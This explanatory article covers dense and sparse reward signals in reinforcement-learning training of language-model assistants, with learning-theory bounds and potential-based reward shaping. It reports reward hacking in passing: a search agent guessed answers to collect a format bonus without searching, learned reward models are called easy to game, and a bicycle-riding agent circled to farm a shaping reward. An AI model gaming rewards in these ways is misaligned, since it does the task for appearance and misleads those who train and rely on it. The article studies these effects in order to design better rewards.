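# Dense and sparse reward signals in training AI assistants and in collecting human feedback

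## What makes a reward signal dense or sparse

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, into assistants that answer questions, write software and search the web. The training's designers must choose when the scores arrive and what they contain. A sparse reward comes rarely, typically once at the end of a task, and is often zero. A dense reward gives informative feedback often, for example at every step or every token.

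People can easily state an accurate goal as a sparse reward, such as one for capturing the king in chess, but this gives the learner little feedback, as *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) observes. Dense rewards give more feedback but are harder to specify accurately, and a badly specified reward can produce the wrong behavior.

### The training loop

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to fix an invoice page that leaves out anything bought on the last day of the month. The assistant takes ten steps, which include reading the bug report, searching the code, opening a file, writing a test that reproduces the fault, making an edit, and finally reporting that the fix is done. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next action, which for a language model is the next token. A trajectory is one complete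 attempt, from the developer's request to the final message. A rollout is a trajectory, or the completion of a partial one, sampled from a policy.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the trainer samples responses to a prompt, scores each one for quality, and adjusts the model's parameters to favor the responses with higher scores. Sampling involves chance, so the same request produces different attempts. For example, one may repair the right line while another edits the wrong file. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the trainer samples a group of attempts at each prompt and compares them with one another.

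The comparison produces an advantage for each attempt: how much better it did than the policy's average from the same starting point. In its simplest form, the advantage and the update that uses it are

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \text{update} \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is attempt number $i$, $r_i$ is its score, and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives that attempt probability $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the logarithm of this probability makes the attempt more likely. A policy-gradient update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

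Suppose the assistant tries to fix the invoice bug eight times, and one attempt passes the tests and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The group's average is 0.125. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so the update strongly reinforces the successful attempt and mildly discourages the other seven.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this puts extra weight on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and they dropped the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the same fix, which is to subtract only the group's mean. The difference matters when the scores are noisy. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of how it trained an assistant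 from an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate the advantage of a lone winner in a group of sixteen. With the division, it is 3.75 whether the winner beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit, so random variation in grading can count as much as a real solution. In a paired comparison on a web-search task, their run without the division did better at every matched check.

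### Why identical scores teach nothing

If all eight attempts at the invoice bug fail, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward does not change the policy. The same is true if all eight succeed. Changing the score for a failure does not help. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but eight scores of −1 average −1, so every advantage is still 0. If the formula also divides by the standard deviation, the result is zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then explicitly set the advantage to 0.

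On a hard task, most groups provide no training signal. If the policy succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so roughly 124 of every 125 groups provide no signal. At a 1% success rate the chance is 7.7%, and at 10% it is 57%. Larger groups help, but they require more compute. With 64 attempts per problem, the number that Chang and colleagues used for programming puzzles, the chance in the 0.1% case rises to about 6%, roughly in proportion to the extra compute. These wasted attempts are one reason end-of-task rewards require a lot of data.

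If a policy's success rate is zero, increasing the group size does not help. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that cannot sample a single correct trajectory gets no reward signal to improve on. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation in full. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced it in none of 10,000 samples before training and none of 10,000 afterward.

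Easy tasks waste effort in the same way. Chang and colleagues trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web, and they ran the starting policy eight times on each candidate question. It never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so nearly half could contribute no gradient. They kept the roughly 2,200 questions that it solved one to three times. *DAPO* describes a system that deals with the problem during training by drawing extra prompts and discarding every group of answers that is all right or all wrong. Adding this filter to the team's other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, from 42 to 50.

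*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this behavior a natural curriculum, because learning concentrates on prompts at the edge of what the policy can do. A curriculum is a set or sequence of training tasks that includes easier ones leading to the hard one. As the policy improves, it starts to succeed occasionally on prompts it always failed before, and those prompts become useful. But this depends on someone having supplied tasks the policy can sometimes solve. If the invoice bug is the only task and the policy never fixes it, there is no such prompt for learning to concentrate on.

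### Four meanings of "dense"

Researchers use "dense" for several properties, so they sometimes give opposite labels to the same reward. When a company trains an assistant on human preferences, an automatic scorer typically gives one number to each finished response. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls that signal dense, while Shuyuan Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, calls it sparse. Both labels are defensible, because the number comes only once per response but can take almost any value, so it usually distinguishes one response from another.

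The invoice bug shows the four properties apart.

| What varies | Sparse setting | Dense setting |
|---|---|---|
| How often a score arrives | One score after step ten | A score after each of the ten steps |
| How often the score is non-zero | A check after every step that returns 0 until the whole fix works | The same ten checks, with 0.1 for reproducing the fault, 0.1 for opening the right file, and so on |
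| How much each score tells | "Fail" | 17 of 20 tests pass |
| What share of outputs a person judges | A developer reviews one finished fix in a thousand | A developer reviews every finished fix |

How often a team scores the work and how much information the scores carry can vary independently. A team can run a check after each of ten steps and get only zeros, or it can learn a lot from a single score at the end.

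A reward signal is denser when scores arrive more often. An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. Much current training uses sparse rewards. For example, Chang and colleagues trained a coding agent that makes tens to hundreds of tool calls on a task. A program then runs the task's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. They gave no reward for individual steps.

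A single final score makes it hard to tell which actions in a trajectory caused the result, a problem called credit assignment. The formula above gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the assistant opens the wrong file at step three, works carefully for seven more steps, and fails, the update discourages the careful steps as much as the mistake. Over many attempts, training should still favor the helpful steps because they appear more often in successes, but the signal is noisy and gets noisier as tasks get longer. Chenchen Zhang cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

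One measure of reward density is how often the score is non-zero. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines density as the fraction of a task's possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is typically zero. A transition consists of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. A task is sparse when that fraction is positive but far below one.

They then show that density is a poor guide to difficulty. Their example map has 101 transitions, three of which give a reward for reaching the goal, so its density is about 3.0%. Removing four unrewarded transitions raises the density to about 3.1%, but an agent exploring at random then reaches the goal less often because useful routes are gone. In a second experiment, they added rewards for getting past an obstacle and delayed them by up to four steps. The density was the same for every delay, but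 agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner after they passed the obstacle.

The group-relative update depends on whether scores differ within a group, so checking for non-zero scores is slightly the wrong test. A bonus that every attempt earns cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group's mean.

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and reaches that maximum only when passing and failing are equally likely. At a 0.1% success rate, the average verdict carries about a hundredth of a bit. The usual remedy is to give partial credit. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) describes training models to put the parts of a document back in order, and compares a "dense" reward that gives credit for a partly correct order with a "sparse" one that gives credit only for an exact match. The two worked about equally well on a Llama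 model, but the exact-match reward did much worse on a Qwen model, so how much partial credit helps seems to depend on the model.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), from Meta, similarly uses "dense" for graded scores and "sparse" for pass/fail checks. Clay and colleagues' edit-distance score, which measures how close a text is to the target quotation, is "dense" in this sense, though they note that it does not give a reward per token. *Hybrid Reinforcement* also shows that graded scorers sometimes give high marks to incorrect answers that a strict checker would reject.

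More detail in a score is useful only if the detail is accurate. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats informativeness as a separate property of a reward, defined as how effectively it gives the learner useful signals, and notes that it is hard to quantify. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly explains that training on human preferences works with one score per response because the scores, though very sparse, are typically very informative and accurate.

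Feedback density is how finely, how often and on what share of outputs people give judgments. It can be close to zero while the policy receives a score on every attempt. In the last stage of the Amazon project, an automatic scorer rated the model's own responses throughout training, and Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human labels. People can also judge more finely by marking single steps of the invoice fix as good or bad, which takes more of their time per task.

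### Where the scores come from

Most assistants get their rewards from human preferences and from programs that check results. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training that comes after a model's initial training on text into three methods. Instruction tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Preference tuning adjusts it toward responses that people like, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a math problem with a known answer or fixing a bug in code that has tests.

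RLHF has three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human judgments, usually by showing people two responses and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model. A reward model learns from human judgments or other labels to score outputs automatically. Finally, developers run the training loop with the reward model supplying the scores, so a limited number of human comparisons can produce a very large number of rewards.

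After instruction tuning, the Amazon project's 2026 pipeline has stages for reasoning, programming, instruction following, general tool use, software work and web search, with RLHF last. Chang and colleagues chose the order largely by how easily a policy could game each reward. The learned reward model used in RLHF is much easier to fool than a program that checks a final number, so they put it at the end, where the policy spends the least time training against it.

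A reward proxy is an automatic score that stands in for the judgment people would give after careful thought. Reward models and tests are both proxies. For example, a fix might pass all twenty invoice tests but break the annual report, and a developer who read the change closely would reject it. Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

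Dense rewards give a policy more ways to earn reward without doing the task. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the original one to guide learning. For example, the search agent in the Amazon project received a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing, without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. They acknowledge that a policy could still make a couple of idle searches and then answer from memory, and they check for this by reading trajectories.

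A format bonus is a minor addition to the reward for a task the policy could already sometimes do. Decisions about rewards are harder when the policy cannot do the task at all, or when no program can check the result. These cases raise three questions. How does using one final score or many intermediate ones affect what a policy learns, and how quickly? Can adding intermediate rewards help a policy that never succeeds start to succeed, if nobody supplies easier practice tasks? How detailed and how frequent should people's judgments of an assistant be, given how closely the available proxy matches them?

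## Theoretical results on rewards that arrive only at the end

A learner that sees only the total reward at the end of a task has to work out which steps earned it. Theorists measure how much harder this makes learning by comparing how many trajectories a learner needs when each comes with one total and when every step comes with its own correct score. The gap varies by task from a moderate multiple to an exponential one, and depends mostly on how the steps combine into a total and how well the learner's data cover the good steps.

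### How much information a final verdict carries

The simplest argument counts bits. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, its verdict carries on average

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, and never more than one. At a 1% success rate the figure is about 0.08 bits, so a learner needs more than 12 attempts to receive a single bit.

Predicting text provides much more information by this measure, because every token brings a correction. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the ceiling at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, splits learning efficiency into samples per unit of computation and bits per sample, and argues that reinforcement learning usually does worse on both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance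 Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that long pass/fail tasks give a model less than one bit per million tokens it generates. That is roughly a millionth of what initial training on text offers per unit of computation.

Such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from an attempt. Estimating how many attempts a task takes also requires knowing how many bits the model needs to learn, and that number can be small. A model that already knows a careful and a careless way to do arithmetic needs about one bit to learn which one earns reward. Much of the information in ordinary text, meanwhile, concerns names and phrasing that are irrelevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes how its author at first accepted the bit-counting argument, then could not explain why reinforcement learning on language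 models kept succeeding.

The low bit count does have a practical use. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library for this kind of training, repeats an estimate of about one bit per episode and concludes that reinforcement learning often needs only a small set of added trainable parameters.

### Recovering step scores from totals

To estimate the number of attempts, theorists usually model the task as a Markov decision process with $H$ steps. At step $h$ the policy is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^\star(s_h,a_h)$. The state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

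Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied a learner that has a fixed dataset of trajectories from an earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and cannot collect more. The dataset lists the reward of every step under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards, $R$, under outcome supervision.

We can infer a good deal about individual steps from total rewards when different trajectories share some steps. Suppose a reviewer gives each finished invoice fix one grade. Attempts that write a test and then correct the date filter get 0.7, those that write a test and then patch the display get 0.4, and those that skip the test and correct the filter get 0.5. By subtraction, writing the test adds 0.2, and correcting the filter adds 0.3 more than patching the display. An attempt that skips the test and patches the display should then get 0.2, even if the data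 contain no such attempt.

Jia and colleagues do this with least-squares regression. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)\in\mathcal D_O}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the dataset of trajectories with their total rewards. The learner can fit $\hat r$ on half of the data, use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and pass the result to any algorithm that requires step rewards.

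Their Theorem 1 limits the damage from using $\hat r$ in place of the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D_O|}}$$

On the left, $J(\pi)$ is the average true total the policy earns, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average total the fitted rewards would assign to it. On the right, $|\mathcal{D}_O|$ is the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Quadrupling the data halves the error. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for a given error by eight, if coverage stays the same.

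The remaining symbol, $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$, measures coverage. For each step, state and action, the coverage ratio is how often $\pi$ reaches that state and takes that action, divided by how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$ did so. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy always opens the right file from the starting state and the old one did so in 5% of attempts, the ratio for that step is 20.

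Earlier analyses seemed to require that the data cover whole trajectories, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks at random between two actions at each of 20 steps. At each step, either action appears in half of the attempts, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is at most 2. But a policy that always makes the same 20 choices produces its one trajectory $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ times as often as the random policy does.

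The heavier demand is there because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. The rewards might be 0.3 too high for an action at step 3 and 0.3 too low for one at step 7, yet every total in the data would look right. The estimated total for a new policy that takes the first action but avoids the second would then be 0.3 too high.

Jia and colleagues rule this out, for the most part, with the Markov property. Write $f$ for the error in a step's reward, and consider a state that the data visit often, such as "the test exists and the right file is open". Given that state, what happened earlier and what happens later are independent, so the variances of their errors add:

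$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau)\mid s_h\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\text{before } s_h)\mid s_h\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\text{after } s_h)\mid s_h\big)$$

If the accumulated error before this state differed much between trajectories, later steps could not reliably cancel the difference, and the totals would fit poorly. When the totals fit well, the accumulated error is therefore nearly constant at every common state. The exceptions must be rare in the data, and the new policy reaches them at most $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ times as often. Almost all of its trajectories then pass only through states where the accumulated error is nearly constant, so the error of the whole sum stays small. The added error from changing policy depends on this per-step ratio and some powers of $H$, not on a ratio that multiplies across steps.

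The same argument works when people only compare pairs of trajectories, as in RLHF, but the bound includes an extra factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the maximum total reward of a trajectory. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for converting the difference between two trajectories' total rewards into the probability that a person prefers one of them. When one trajectory is far better, people nearly always choose it, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

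### When the learner has to explore

A learner given a fixed dataset doesn't have to find good steps itself. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that gathers its own data and sees only the total reward after each trajectory. They measured difficulty by coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is the coverage ratio that the best possible dataset would achieve against every policy the learner might consider. Coverability is therefore a property of the task rather than of any particular dataset.

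Chen and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm. In each round, it picks the reward model and value estimates that predict the most reward among those that fit the totals observed so far. It follows the resulting policy for the first $h$ steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy for the rest, and repeats this for every $h$ from 1 to $H$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's average total, it needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is roughly the number of parameters in the reward and value models. They find that this bound differs by a factor of about $H$ from the bound for an established algorithm that receives a reward at each step.

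The learner has to choose the reward model and the value estimates together. It can fail forever if it fits a reward model first and then explores with it, which seems like the natural extension of the fixed-data method. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example where only the second step involves a real choice, between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$.

| | First step | Second step, $a_1$ | Second step, $a_2$ | Total with $a_1$ | Total with $a_2$ |
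|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mistaken rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that has tried only $a_2$ has seen only totals of 0.39, which fit both rows. If it settles on the mistaken row, $a_2$ looks best, so it keeps choosing $a_2$ and never sees the total that would correct it. The loss is only 0.01, but no amount of further data removes it. With step rewards, the first trajectory would have shown 0.20 at the first step, which would have identified the correct row.

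Chen and colleagues also built a task in which end-only rewards are exponentially worse. It has just two steps, so the length of the task has nothing to do with it. A hidden direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space is the right answer, and the learner's first action is to guess a direction $a$ from a long list of candidates. The product $a\cdot v$ is 1 for a correct guess and smaller for a wrong one. The average rewards are

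$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[\max(a\cdot v-b,\,0)+a\cdot v+1\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-a\cdot v\big]$$

The threshold $b$ is high enough that $\max(a\cdot v-b,0)$ is zero for every wrong guess. Each step's reward includes the term $a\cdot v$, which shows how close the guess was, but with opposite signs. In the total the two cancel:

$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(a\cdot v-b,\,0)$$

With $b = 2/3$, every wrong guess has an average total reward of 2/3, and the right guess has 7/9. A learner that sees only totals can't tell whether one wrong guess is closer than another, so it has to try the candidates one by one. The number of candidates can grow as $1.5^{d/2}$, which is about 640 million for $d = 100$. A learner that sees the second step's reward can estimate $a\cdot v$ directly, and known methods then need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, or $10{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ for $d =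 100$.

### The price of a longer task

Jia and colleagues left open how many of the powers of $H$ in their bound are necessary. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answered this for fixed datasets in which the total reward is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm needs on the order of $H^4 C_{\mathsf{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case when coverage is good. Their totals can reach $H$, whereas Jia and colleagues cap them at 1. On Ren and Xie's scale, the older bound grows as $H^5$, so the new one is smaller by a factor of $H$.

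Ren and Xie cite an earlier result that a learner with step rewards needs at least on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ when the reward arrives only at the end to compressing $H$ scores into one. Since the step-reward figure is a lower bound, step rewards could reduce the number of trajectories needed in the worst case by at most a factor of $H$.

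Their hard example shows why learning is harder when the only reward arrives at the end. At each step, one of two actions has an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other has an average reward of $(1-\Delta)/2$. The label at the end is randomly either $H$ or 0, with probabilities that make its average equal the true total. One wrong action lowers the chance of the high label by $\Delta/H$. With $H = 20$ steps and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is half a percentage point.

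The number of flips needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size, so finding the better action takes on the order of $(20/0.1)^2 = 40{,}000$ trajectories. If every step returned its own pass or fail with the same averages, the gap would be ten percentage points, and finding the better action would take on the order of 100 trajectories. Step scores therefore reduce the number of trajectories by a factor of $H^2$ on this task. The reduction in the worst-case comparison is only a factor of $H$, because the hardest tasks for a learner with step rewards are different ones, where it must also learn how actions change the state.

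How much data a factor of $H$ adds depends on what counts as a step. In the software-repair setup that Chenchen Zhang cites, it means 64 times as much data if a step is a turn, and 131,000 times as much if a step is a token.

### When every step has to succeed

All of these bounds for fixed data assume that the total is a sum. Many tasks are less forgiving. Ren and Xie consider an all-success objective, in which each step either succeeds or fails and the trajectory is worth 1 only if every step succeeds:

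$$R(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h),\qquad r_h\in\{0,1\}$$

Their example works like a combination lock. Each of the $H$ steps offers two actions, one of them right, and the data come from a policy that chooses at random. For any learner that sees only the final results of $n$ trajectories, there is some combination for which the average shortfall from the best policy is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

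To bring the shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs $n\cdot 2^{1-H}$ to exceed 1/2, so $n$ must exceed $2^{H-2}$. For $H = 20$, that is $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ trajectories. A dataset of that size has only about a 22% chance of containing any successes. With step rewards, one trajectory is enough, because wherever a step failed, the other action was right.

Coverage of single steps is excellent in this example, since $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2. But nearly every total is 0, and subtracting one zero from another gives no information about the steps. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. The combination contains 20 bits, and the outcome of a random attempt provides about 0.00002 bits, so identifying the combination with certainty takes at least 978,000 attempts.

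The result depends heavily on how bad the starting policy is. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, a 20-step task looks like this:

| Success rate per step | All 20 steps succeed | Attempts per success | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | 0.00002 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 | 0.94 |

The exponential barrier applies to a policy that is close to guessing. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time already succeeds often enough to learn from final results.

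How much partial labels help depends on what they check. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate form of supervision that labels every $k$th step as correct or incorrect. On the 20-step lock, labeling every fifth step would reveal four of the choices but still leave the learner with $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations to search. Checking whether each block of five steps was entirely correct would help far more, because each block has only 32 combinations and the learner could work on all four blocks at once.

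There are many other ways to combine steps between sums and locks. Ren and Xie show that for a class of them, the amount of data needed stays polynomial in $H$ if two numbers stay small. The first measures how similar the final results of two different sets of step rewards can look. The second measures how much of the difference remains when the learner works backward from the end of the task to value each step. The first number is more than ten million for the 20-step lock. The method also requires the learner to know the rule that combines the steps.

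### Why the results are compatible

Chen and colleagues' positive and negative results both concern a learner that explores, but the upper bound in the positive result grows with the coverability coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$. In the hidden-direction task every candidate is a separate action, so even an ideal dataset has to cover all of them, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least as large as the number of candidates. The upper bound is therefore also exponential in $d$. Step rewards avoid this exponential dependence because their formula lets the learner use one guess to learn about all the other candidates, and the total reward hides that part of the formula.

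Jia and colleagues' theorem applies only when the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards, so it does not cover the combination lock. It also allows for a loss that grows as a power of $H$, and Ren and Xie then measured this loss. When Jia and colleagues call the two kinds of supervision statistically equivalent, they mean that neither needs exponentially more data than the other. One could still need 20 times as many trajectories, which may matter to a developer who has to pay for them.

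### Which assumptions fit a language model

The biggest problem is the definition of a state. A language model usually conditions on all the text so far, so two attempts that open the same file after different reasoning are in different states, and the last state contains the whole trajectory. In their analysis of a preference-training method, Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. Their theorem still holds, but it loses the advantage that made it surprising.

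How much this matters depends on how far training moves the policy. If the new policy doubles the probability of its chosen action at each of 20 steps, the ratio for the trajectory is about a million. If it raises each probability by 5%, the ratio is 2.7. The theory is therefore more reassuring about refining a policy that already does fairly well than about teaching it something new. A coarser definition of the state could also help, because whether an invoice fix works depends on the code in the repository and hardly at all on the words the assistant used while making it. But a learner would have to know this to use it.

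Real tasks also fall between a sum and a lock. A program that returns 1 only when all tests pass resembles the all-success objective, and Ren and Xie argue that reward models for mathematical reasoning effectively impose that objective, because they treat a solution as correct only if every step is. But an assistant that opens the wrong file can close it and open another, so a single failed step seldom ruins an attempt. Tasks that allow such recovery are easier than the lock, though irreversible steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, bring a task closer to it.

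Models may also learn about individual steps from final results alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes models that write out their thoughts about a piece of reasoning and then predict whether its outcome is right. If the predictions are accurate and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, the written thoughts must contain information about which steps were correct. This guarantee weakens when training does not produce accurate predictions or when the steps determine the outcome only loosely. The amount of information guaranteed also cannot exceed the uncertainty about the outcome, so it is very small on a task where almost every attempt fails.

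None of the theorems describes the algorithms that companies run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their main method involves an inefficient optimization problem, and they offer a simpler method for tasks in which an action fully determines the next state, as when a model appends a token to its text. GRPO uses neither method, since it does not estimate what each step contributed. Jia and colleagues suggest that if step rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than the information in the data. That is a reasonable guess where their assumptions hold, but testing it requires training runs that compare step rewards with rewards given only at the end.

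The theorems also assume that the step rewards are correct. Suppose a scorer for the 20-step lock consistently marks the wrong action as right at one step. A learner that trusts the scorer will get the other 19 choices right and still fail every attempt. A reward based only on the final result would rarely be earned, but it would never go to that failing sequence.

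## Which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

An added reward can encourage progress toward the goal and still let the agent earn more reward by doing something else. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning more reward on each lap for the part that headed toward the goal.

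The same thing happens in a task small enough to work out by hand. A learner stands on a line, four moves from a goal that pays 5 and ends the task. To help, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each move closer, while moves away cost nothing. Later rewards count for less: the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, so the learner multiplies a reward that comes $t$ moves from now by $0.95^t$. Walking straight to the goal earns

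$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3\,(1+5) \approx 8.0$$

Stepping forward and back forever earns

$$1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.95^2} \approx 10.3$$

The best plan is to walk to the last square before the goal and pace there, which earns 11.2. Without the added reward, walking to the goal earns 4.3 and pacing earns nothing, so the added reward reverses the ranking.

Subtracting 1 for each move away from the goal would remove the advantage of pacing. But the bonuses would still be worth 3.7 to a learner that walks to the goal and 0.5 to one that paces. In a task with several possible endings, a difference like that could determine which ending the learner prefers.

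### A bonus that every policy earns equally

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides present, gave a form of bonus that adds the same amount to every policy's total. The designer first gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

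Suppose a trajectory passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign when the learner arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only those for the first and last states. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the learner started. The same holds for a task that never ends if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then approaches zero as $T$ grows.

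In the example, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so the learner's starting point has potential −4 and the goal has potential 0.

| Behavior from four moves away | Bonus for each move | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 1.15, 1.10, 1.05, 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Step forward and back forever | 1.15, −0.80, 1.15, −0.80, … | 4.0 |
| Stand still forever | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, … | 4.0 |

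With the goal's own reward included, walking to the goal earns 8.3 and the other two behaviors each earn 4.0. The gap of 4.3 is the same as it was with no bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that individual moves around a loop can still earn reward. But a learner cannot raise its total by looping.

### The theorem and its conditions

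Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, in any Markov decision process, adding a potential-based reward does not change which policies are optimal.

The proof uses the optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the average discounted total that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. With the bonus, this becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term is the same for every action available in a state, so the best action does not change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for the Q-function of any policy, which means shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

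The conditions matter most at the end of a trajectory. In a task with a definite end, designers normally set the potential of every final state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this requirement also applies to attempts that the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. With no discounting, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

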